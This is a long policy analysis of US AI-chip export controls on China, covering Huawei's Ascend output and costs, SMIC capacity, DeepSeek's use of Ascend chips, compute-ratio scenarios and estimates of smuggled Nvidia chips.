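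In Huang's account, a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's. Huawei earns the revenue, and its customers' engineers find faults in its software and write programs for its chips. Over several years the product improves, and eventually Huawei can sell it abroad. Meanwhile, Nvidia loses revenue that would have paid for research. Huang said in May 2025 that China's AI market was worth $50 billion and was "effectively closed to US industry".

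Mueller, who directs a research group called the Internet Governance Project, does not sell chips, but he reaches a similar conclusion in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. He argues that the controls help the Chinese Communist Party get the self-sufficiency it already wants, because they cut off Chinese companies that had been willing customers of American firms. He also suspects that a few large American companies lobby for the controls to protect themselves from foreign competition. He compares the controls to the US government's attempt to control cryptography in the 1990s, which business and civil society forced it to abandon. The internet became more secure as a result, and American firms came to lead the market. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because only a few companies can make advanced chips, whereas anyone could copy encryption software.

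The Asia Society piece disputes that American controls created China's ambition to be self-sufficient in semiconductors. China has pursued that goal since 2014 and has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, much of that wastefully. The piece is right, but this doesn't refute Mueller's point about the customers. Before 2022 the Chinese government wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, but the companies bought Nvidia's because they were better. The controls removed that choice and gave private firms their own reason to make Huawei's products work.

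Huang's statements are not all consistent. In May 2026 he said China had "all the chips they need" (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*). In his written testimony to the Senate on December 3, he said China, like every other global power, wants the most sophisticated AI chips (Huang (2026), *Statement of Jensen Huang*). If China had all the chips it needed, its buyers would not pay smugglers large markups, and more American sales would do little to hold back Huawei.

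### Would sales keep China dependent?

The backfire case includes a proposal to let Chinese developers keep using American chips so that they stay dependent on American suppliers. They write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and switching to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. As long as they have no reason to do that work, Huawei's software stays immature and Washington can still threaten to withhold American chips.

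The Chinese government also understands that buying American chips could make the country dependent on them, and Mueller himself notes that it has been discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's. In 2026, Beijing held back imports of the H200 after Washington had approved sales. EconoTimes reports that H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in July. Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s its licenses covered, and it took a $400 million charge related to the chip in the first half of its financial year. Selling chips to China cannot make it dependent on them if its government limits purchases to prevent that. Defenders of the proposal can reply that the offer came too late, after three years of controls had convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable.

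Chinese developers' dependence on purchased chips also gives Washington only weak leverage. Chips keep working for years after delivery, so a cutoff would hurt a Chinese developer only gradually, as its rivals moved to newer hardware and its own machines wore out. Carrying out the threat would also end its usefulness, because every Chinese buyer would then switch to Huawei for good. When compute is rented, the data center's owner keeps the chips and can end access the same day. Policymakers who wanted China to depend on American compute would therefore prefer renting to selling, and would prefer the rented chips to be in American-owned data centers rather than foreign-owned ones.

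The Asia Society piece adds that selling Nvidia chips to China could help Huawei abroad, because Chinese developers that buy them leave more of Huawei's scarce output for export. Those developers also get hardware that Chinese factories could not have produced, with memory and packaging that China cannot yet make at scale. Huang's fear that Huawei will take foreign markets could come true under either policy, since controls give Huawei more revenue and experience at home and sales leave it more chips to export. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how many chips Huawei can make, and that number is small for the next few years.

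### What Chinese leaders and developers say

Chinese leaders regard China's reliance on American chips as a weakness they want to eliminate, and they admit they have not yet done so. Pottinger (2026), a former deputy national security adviser, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Xi Jinping had instructed the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies. In October Xi called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors, and in December Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion in subsidies for the industry. Huawei sounds more confident. It concedes that each of its chips is inferior to Nvidia's, but markets systems of up to 8,192 chips as competitors to Nvidia's best.

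DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the chip bans were holding the company back, and in a December 2025 technical paper the company again blamed limited access to compute. According to the Asia Society piece, Chinese AI executives call computing power the only bottleneck on their competitiveness abroad.

American supporters of the controls selected many of these quotations, and a company that trails its rivals has reason to blame its equipment. Still, the complaints are consistent with the government's import limits, because the government can accept some years of shortage in return for an independent chip industry, while developers have to compete now. In late 2025 McGuire judged that China had refused the H20 as a bargaining ploy to get better chips. The H200s that sat in Hong Kong a year later make that explanation less convincing. Washington had by then offered a much better chip, and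 Beijing still held most of them back. Beijing may again have been holding out for something better, but the simpler explanation is that it wants self-reliance, as it says.

### How far apart the positions are

Many participants in this dispute mix the three positions. RAND wants stricter controls and says that they "impose cumulative constraints rather than creating absolute barriers". Chatham House predicts that the controls will largely fail, yet accepts that they limit the compute of Chinese companies. McGuire expects the Chinese shortage to get worse, but he measures the value of the H200 in terms of delay. He estimates that three million of them in 2026 would have given China as much new compute that year as it could otherwise make in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Even Huang told the Senate that America should be first in line for the best chips and have access to more of them than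 anyone else, a principle that accepts a compute gap and leaves only its size in dispute.

Most people in this debate would agree that the controls have raised Chinese developers' costs and lengthened their timelines. Hardly anyone thinks these developers get compute as cheaply as American ones, or expects the controls to keep a given capability from China forever. The disagreement is about how long the delay is, whether it grows, and whether it justifies the controls' downsides.

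### Self-improving AI and the value of a delay

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, traces much of this disagreement to beliefs about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. Frontier developers have done this for years in limited ways, such as letting models write code. In the full version, models would build their successors without human intervention. Rhodium Group thinks this is not yet possible but may be near. The two sides disagree about whether full recursive self-improvement would give the first developer to reach it a decisive lead, or whether its effects would spread gradually.

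Anthropic and many China hawks expect something like a decisive lead soon. They think the American advantage in compute counts most within a window of months, so any delay in tightening the controls could waste it. Anthropic also favors limits on the speed of frontier development, which it thinks the United States can accept only if China slows down too. Huang and his allies describe self-improvement as another normal step in AI development. Mueller goes further and denies that there is a race: "There is no finish line."

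Beliefs about how quickly AI will advance and spread affect both how much a delay is worth and the period over which to judge the controls. If AI research is about to speed up enormously, a six-month lead might decide who controls an extremely powerful technology. If AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, a six-month lead matters far less than the harm from a stronger Huawei in 2035. China cannot build many advanced chip factories in two years, but it probably can in fifteen. Over that longer period, the controls look more like a tax combined with a large subsidy to Chinese chipmakers.

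Rhodium Group estimated how two policies might affect compute. In one scenario, the Trump administration lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the large American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces strict controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licenses. The figures below show how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030.

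| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

In 2027 the ratio would be about 7 under the rental policy and 12 under strict enforcement. If frontier compute triples every year and the follower copies nothing, that difference is about six months of delay. By 2030 strict enforcement would add about six months of delay if Chinese production grows fast and about thirteen if it grows slowly. Copying would shorten all of these delays.

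The same table allows a rough test of the backfire argument. In the case most favorable to that argument, Chinese production grows fast only because of strict enforcement and would otherwise have grown slowly. The American advantage in 2030 would then be fivefold with or without strict enforcement. If Chinese production would have grown at the same rate anyway, strict enforcement leaves a larger gap. On Rhodium's numbers, strict controls therefore don't shrink the American lead in compute by 2030, even if Huang is entirely right about how Huawei responds. They could still shrink it later, when a stronger Chinese industry has had more time to grow. The ratios also leave out the foreign markets that Huang is most concerned about.

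Fast AI self-improvement could strengthen or weaken the case for strict controls. Automated researchers need compute, which favors the country with more chips. But if they discover much more efficient methods and those methods leak, a developer with few chips benefits too. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between its two scenarios, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and the advisers with influence there keep changing.

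### Where the evidence could change minds

Five factual questions separate the positions, apart from values and predictions about self-improvement.

- **Weaker chips.** McGuire thinks that China cannot make enough inferior chips to match the total compute of superior ones. Huawei's strategy assumes that it can. The answer depends on how many chips its factories can turn out, what it costs to power them, and how well thousands of them work together.
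- **Smuggling.** Huang used to express certainty that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, as CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* recalls. On December 3, 2026, he told senators that he believed smuggling was going on, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, measured by the power they draw. Hardly anyone now disputes that smuggling happens. The open questions are whether the quantity is large compared with what a frontier developer needs, and whether better enforcement could reduce it much.
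- **Rental.** If Chinese developers rented heavily abroad before November 2026, the controls were mostly a tax until then, and the new rule could turn them into something closer to a cap. Rhodium Group considers closing both smuggling and unregulated remote access a precondition for any coherent policy, including a permissive one.
- **Algorithms.** Chatham House thinks that better methods reduce the need for chips. RAND thinks that they are worth most to whoever has the most chips. Both can be true, so what matters is how quickly methods spread and whether some of them work only at a scale that a restricted developer cannot reach.
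- **The cause of the gap.** Chinese models trail American ones by several months. If China really equals the United States in everything except compute, as McGuire says, chips are the natural explanation. If Chinese companies also have less money for reasons unrelated to the controls, or less access to the best data and researchers, the controls deserve less of the credit. The gap might then persist even if Washington allowed unlimited sales.

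## Can many older-generation chips replace fewer advanced ones?

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by using many more of them. This works in principle, because developers can split training and inference among thousands of processors, and a model turns out much the same whether it is trained on 10,000 fast chips or 50,000 slow ones. Each step of the workaround requires extra money, power or engineering time. These requirements look manageable for a developer that can get the chips, but Huawei makes too few to meet demand.

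### Making chips with older machines

In lithography, a chip factory prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Netherlands has kept them out of China under American pressure. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has to use the previous generation of machines, whose wavelength is too long to print the finest layers of a 7-nanometer chip in one pass. It prints each of these layers in several passes, shifting the pattern slightly each time. The extra passes take machine time, so the factory produces fewer wafers, and a small misalignment between passes can ruin a chip.

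SMIC has made considerable progress with this technique. *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's newest process, N+3. Some of its metal lines are closer together than those in a chip made with Intel's advanced 18A process. But a chip's quality depends on more than line spacing. According to Epoch AI, N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the same phone processor is still much less efficient than its foreign competitors.

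Defects are the other cost. If they fall at random on the wafer, the yield, or share of working dies (the individual pieces of silicon), is roughly

yield ≈ e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimeter and A is the area of the die. Large dies therefore suffer most. In Epoch AI's example, a defect rate that lets 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter phone chips work would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter AI dies working. By the same formula, the 665-square-millimeter dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C would have a yield of 18 percent, and the 400-square-millimeter dies in its successor, the Ascend 950, 35 percent.

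That probably explains why Huawei made the dies smaller. Huawei got many of the 910C's dies from TSMC through a front company, in violation of the controls, while the 950 depends mostly on SMIC. As a result, the 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, is slower than the 910C, its flagship for 2025. The 950 counts as about 0.5 H100-equivalents on 8-bit numbers, against 0.76 for the 910C on 16-bit numbers (the 910C has no hardware for the 8-bit format). The 950's new number formats make it more useful than this measure suggests.

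Manufacturers can also join several dies in one package, on a base whose fine wiring connects them to each other and to the memory. Huawei relies on this method for much of its progress, because SMIC's next process will raise transistor density by only about 20 percent. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, say Huawei plans a sevenfold gain in performance over two generations, partly from bigger packages and partly from simpler number formats. A bigger package has more places to fail, and a failure wastes all the good dies and memory inside it.

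Huawei also wants to start stacking AI dies on top of each other in 2030, a method it is first trying on phones. At the defect rate above, about half of the two-layer phone stacks would work, but only about 1 percent of stacks made from 800-square-millimeter dies would.

### Linking hundreds of chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks, with optical cables between the racks, so they can work as one large machine. Nvidia's comparable system, the NVL72, has 72 chips in a single rack. Each 910C is about a third as fast as the Nvidia chip, but Huawei's system has more than five times as many chips. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis puts the Huawei system's total at 300,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, almost double the NVL72's.

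The larger system uses a lot of power. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that 42 CloudMatrix systems draw about 23 megawatts, or 550 kilowatts each. An Nvidia B200 chip does about twice as much arithmetic per unit of energy as a 910C chip, according to figures from Blablová and Rahman.

A larger cluster is also harder to keep running. Suppose each chip fails once every five years on average. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, one fails about every four hours, and in a cluster of 50,000, about every 50 minutes. Because the chips work in step, one failure can stop the whole training run, and the developer then has to restart from the last saved copy. Additional switches and optical parts cause further failures.

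Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in late 2026 and links up to 8,192 chips. At that size, Huawei can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. Neighboring chips exchange data quickly, but data for distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. Software has to keep most traffic between nearby chips, which is easier for some models than for others. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well the system performs when all its chips work on one task.

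Software takes the most engineering effort. Huawei's CANN is years behind Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that developers described crashes and poor documentation, and that Huawei sent teams of engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help move their code. Bad software can waste more performance than a bad chip. In one test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as many tokens with one inference program as with another.

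### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with Nvidia's B300. The table gives arithmetic speed in TFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second. Huawei has not published a price, so the $20,000 figure is an assumption.

| | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Price (approx.) | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Arithmetic on 4-bit numbers | 2,000 TFLOPS | 13,500 TFLOPS |
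| Arithmetic per dollar | 0.10 TFLOPS | 0.34 TFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s |

A dollar buys 3.4 times less arithmetic from Huawei than from Nvidia, but about the same memory bandwidth. The gap in arithmetic per dollar is smaller than the nearly sevenfold gap in speed because the Huawei chip costs half as much. Nvidia's large profit margins leave room for a cheaper competitor, and the Chinese government helps cover the cost of SMIC's low yields.

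The result depends on the number format. On 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek uses for training, the B300 is only about 4.5 times as fast, and the penalty per dollar falls to a factor of about 2.3. The penalty will probably rise again as Nvidia's next generation reaches customers. Epoch AI expects the speed gap per chip to reach a factor of 17.5 in 2027.

Specifications also overstate a chip's performance in use, and more so for training. Cunningham estimates how many Ascends it takes to match one GB300, Nvidia's system-level version of the B300. The last column below gives rough cost multipliers based on those ratios, assuming, as above, that an Ascend costs half as much.

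| Task | Ascends per GB300 | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Holding and moving data in memory | 2 | 1 |
| Inference | 3–5 | 1.5–2.5 |
| Training at the frontier | 8–10 | 4–5 |

Huawei's Ascend chips compete better in inference than in training because inference depends mostly on memory bandwidth, where they are least behind. A developer can also run many independent copies of a model, so a fault in one doesn't stop the others. Training depends more on arithmetic and on the links between chips. Huawei has reported using about 30 percent of its chips' theoretical speed in a large training run, before counting the time lost to failures. The multipliers are too low because they leave out extra networking, floor space and engineers.

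### Why there are so few chips

A rich developer could afford costs two or even five times higher. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia's output would provide 26 times as much computing power because it would include about four times as many chips, each between six and seven times as fast on average.

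Huawei's limited supply holds its customers back more than its chips' lower value for money. If every Huawei chip sold for $20,000 and every Nvidia chip for $40,000, Huawei's output for the year would be worth $30 billion and Nvidia's $236 billion. Huawei's customers would get about a third as much computing power per dollar, but they could spend only an eighth as much, because Huawei would have no more chips to sell. The 910C had sold out in China by August 2026, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that a month later Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home.

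Memory is the main bottleneck. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity, and Huawei has mostly used stockpiled foreign HBM. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that China bought 13 million stacks before the American ban took effect. Samsung delivered 7 million in the month between the ban's announcement and its enforcement. The stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million Huawei 910C chips, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

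In Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, much depends on where the memory comes from. The H100-equivalents below are the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, and their sum is slightly less than Epoch AI's published total.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
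| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Half of the chips have no HBM. The 950PR has less than half the bandwidth of the 950DT. Huawei sells it for the first stage of inference, when the model reads the user's input and arithmetic speed matters more than bandwidth. This design saves scarce memory, but the lower bandwidth makes the chip much less useful for generating answers.

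Chips with Chinese HBM account for about one-seventh of Huawei's output. If Huawei made only those, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power. Epoch AI divides this lead into a 73-fold advantage in usable memory and a 2.7-fold advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte of memory. By 2028, it expects the memory advantage to fall to 11-fold as CXMT expands and the advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte to rise to 9-fold as Nvidia's chips improve, leaving Nvidia about 100 times ahead. Even in an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

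Some observers think SMIC's factories are the tighter limit. Fifteen Chinese chip designers compete for its 7-nanometer capacity (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). SMIC used 93.7 percent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). It can't expand quickly. In November it said that some equipment orders were taking more than 24 months to arrive and that supplies for AI would stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*).

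The two views may describe different companies. 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a Chinese column from July 2026, puts Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity at 43 percent and that of its nearest Chinese competitor, Cambricon, at 11 percent. Huawei could then have enough dies but too little memory, while smaller designers are short of dies. The 93.7 percent figure covers all of SMIC's factories, including those for older and simpler chips, so it doesn't show how full the advanced lines are. With either bottleneck, higher prices hardly increase the number of chips made this year.

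### A large data center seen from above

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. AI chips produce a lot of heat, so *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's power by counting and measuring the rooftop cooling units in satellite images. It leaves out a group of buildings with too little cooling for AI chips. The remaining four have room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapor above a cooling tower and blurred colors on moving fans were clues to which buildings were running.

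Three were in operation by August 2026, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts their power at 170 megawatts and their cost at $6.4 billion. Cottier and Bye estimate that they hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from Huawei's sales and an assumed four-month delay before installation, because the images don't show the chips. Their 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the upper end would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2. The true figure for useful work may be toward the lower end, because DeepSeek researchers found that a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, according to McGuire's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Using that ratio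 instead of 76 percent gives the campus about 64,000 H100-equivalents.

Even so, 81,000 H100-equivalents is a lot of computing power for training one model. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, they could finish the example training run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in about nine days. If Huawei's clusters run at half that efficiency, the run would take less than three weeks. The campus also serves other customers, so a single developer is unlikely to have all of it.

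Growth at the site is slow. Epoch AI expects the fourth building to open in late December 2026 and a fifth in early 2028, which would bring the total to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

Electricity won't stop China from using many older chips in place of fewer advanced ones. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030. Connecting an American data center to the grid can take years. Matching Colossus 2 with the hardware at Horinger would take about 2.4 gigawatts, or 0.2 percent of China's electricity. If Huawei could make enough 910Cs to match Nvidia's entire 2026 output, running them all would take about 4 percent.

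China can therefore run inefficient chips more easily than most countries. Elon Musk has predicted that it will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, partly because of its electricity supply. But spare electricity helps only if there are chips to use it, and for now chips are scarcer than electricity.

### What DeepSeek has done with Ascend chips

Reports that DeepSeek "trained on Huawei chips" can refer to pre-training or post-training. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, is the hardest stage for Huawei's hardware. Post-training resembles inference because most of its computing goes into generating the model's attempts at practice tasks.

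DeepSeek's first known attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. In 2025, it couldn't complete a training run for R2 even after Huawei sent engineers, so it went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support the model. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training, though nobody has said publicly which stage.

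According to a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips, which he considered equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cunningham calculates that these chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day, mostly with the smaller V4 Flash model. Demand from DeepSeek's paying customers was perhaps 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The chips could therefore serve those customers and handle much of the post-training, but this isn't evidence that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them.

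There is now direct evidence for inference. In October 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to serve its models, which runs on Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026)). On December 1 it released the version that serves its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and said these chips were already handling large amounts of user traffic. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the company's figures for the Ascend 950DT. With inputs averaging 98,000 tokens, half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds and then arrived at about 138 tokens per second, which is fast enough for a good commercial service.

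At full load, each chip took in 930,000 input tokens per second, but the system had already processed and stored 97 percent of them, so each chip processed only 26,000 new tokens per second.

DeepSeek also calculated that a chip brings in about 118 yuan ($18) per hour at off-peak prices. At that rate around the clock, it would earn back its assumed price of $20,000 in about seven weeks. This estimate is probably too favorable because it leaves out electricity, networking, staff and idle time. But if it is even roughly right, DeepSeek could pay several times that price for an Ascend and still profit, so the extra cost of inference is not what limits the company.

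The best evidence for pre-training on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a delivery company, which says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips without returning to an earlier saved copy. Cunningham finds the account technically plausible. The model uses about 48 billion parameters for each token and trained on 35 trillion tokens. That comes to 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 33 days of work. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which suggests something like Huawei's older 910B. It didn't disclose how long the run took or how much time it lost to failures, and LongCat is well below the best models in quality.

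A larger run also looks feasible. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3, a much stronger model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Such a run would take about 49 days (range 33 to 146) on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, while the same number of GB300s could in theory finish it in 5 days. The Ascends would cost about $1 billion, and Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in its latest funding round alone.

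Experiments and post-training can take several times as much compute as the final run, so Cunningham thinks a whole program at this scale would need 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year. That is a sixth to a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China's own factories could supply one or two such programs, but not one for each of the country's leading developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

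### Have the restrictions sped up Chinese chipmaking?

Chinese companies' finances give some support to Jensen Huang's argument that the controls help Huawei. SMIC is China's only maker of 7-nanometer-class chips, and designers that can't use TSMC have to buy from it. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the company's profit for the third quarter of 2026 was 123 percent higher than a year earlier, on record revenue of $3.19 billion. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports a forecast that China will meet 66 percent of its own demand for advanced chips by 2035. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues.

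Profits are weak evidence of the effect Huang describes, because the AI boom has raised them for chipmakers everywhere. Software is a better example. DeepSeek worked out how to serve a model well on Ascend chips and then published the code. It would have had less reason to do that if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

More customers don't increase production, though, when factories already sell everything they can make. The controls on equipment and memory hold production down. AI Frontiers argues that without them SMIC would have received its first extreme-ultraviolet machine in 2019, bought many more, and probably become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were no constraint, but only 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM. Both are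 counterfactual forecasts that assume Chinese companies would have bought the additional chips even if Nvidia's had been freely available. Still, a loss of that size is much larger than any gain in output that supporters of the backfire argument have identified.

Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. If the controls caused all of this growth, which is a generous assumption, they added about a million chips a year. That is roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents, or between 2 and 3 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026. Some of those chips also contain foreign memory, so they aren't a sign of self-reliance. The controls have probably reduced production so far.

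The effect could become positive later. Limits on selling finished chips give Huawei customers, but limits on equipment and memory keep it from serving them. If the limits on equipment and memory failed, the limits on chip sales would backfire much more. Chinese factories may also learn to make equipment that they would otherwise have imported. That would take many years to show up in production, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

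### Which forecasts to believe

Patel and colleagues estimate that factories could make 5 million Huawei chips if memory were unlimited. That would be about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, a sixth of Nvidia's output in 2026. The estimate is sometimes taken as a reason to expect much more from Huawei than Epoch AI does, but the two forecasts almost agree for chips with Chinese HBM, at 250,000 to 300,000 from Patel and colleagues and 240,000 from Epoch AI.

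Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile of foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025 and thought slower memory would not suit leading models or large-scale inference, so they concluded that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than the 805,000 it made in 2025. Epoch AI, writing a year later, expects nearly twice as many, because some of the stockpile lasted longer and Huawei designed the 950PR to work without HBM. Forecasters can underestimate Huawei if they treat today's bottleneck as fixed. But the older forecast was right that the best Ascends would be scarce.

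Better information about the memory would resolve most of the disagreement. A teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and taking apart several 950DTs would show whether their memory is Chinese. CXMT's yields matter as much as the size of its factories, but outsiders know little about those yields. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei makes about 1 million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM by 2028. If satellite images and customers' purchases point to several times that many in 2027, the model underestimates the supply of Chinese memory.

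The best test for training would be for DeepSeek or Moonshot to pre-train a near-frontier model entirely on Ascend chips and publish how long the run took and how much time was lost to failures. Those figures would replace the estimated cost multiplier of 4 to 5 with a measured one.

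## How many restricted chips are smuggled, and at what price?

Because Huawei makes too few chips, Chinese companies also buy Nvidia chips that US rules bar anyone from selling to them. Buyers outside China get the chips through ordinary channels and divert them to China, where dealers resell them. The resale breaks no Chinese law, so dealers operate fairly openly. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the hardware review site GamersNexus, concluded that in China "it's just a market" after finding middlemen and independent repair shops working with banned chips.

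Whether this trade turns the export ban into a tax depends on whether dealers can get more chips when buyers offer more money.

### Counting from both ends of the trade

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate covers only chips inside China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

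The estimate combines two simulations, which draw the uncertain inputs at random many times and collect the results. One begins with diversion. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Two cases, involving the American server maker Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of that compute. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, keeping a median of 80 percent, and then scales it up for cases that nobody has found. It assumes that journalists and investigators have detected about a quarter of all diversion. Those medians alone would give

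282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 920,000

The simulation's median is lower, at about 530,000, mainly because many of the Supermicro and Megaspeed chips may never have reached China.

The detection rate affects the estimate most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for other hidden crimes, such as tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Its 90 percent range starts at 10 percent, but the article gives both 60 and 80 percent as the upper end. A true rate of 10 percent would mean eight times as many smuggled chips as a rate of 80 percent.

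The other simulation starts with resale. It multiplies the number of dealers in China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds the chips that buyers import without a dealer. The median estimate for the total is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

The two medians are close, but each simulation's interval is so wide that the two were very likely to overlap. The combined interval is narrower than either, which is justified only if the errors in the two simulations are mostly unrelated. Both rely on a small number of press investigations, and several deals appear in both sets of evidence, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the published interval suggests.

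### Why other estimates are lower

In the CNAS paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They also found 132 online listings for restricted chips in China. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though some of the listings were probably fake.

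ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adopted an estimate of 140,000 smuggled H100-equivalents for 2024 and added 312,000 for 2025. The total of 452,000 is about as much compute as China had legally bought from foreign companies.

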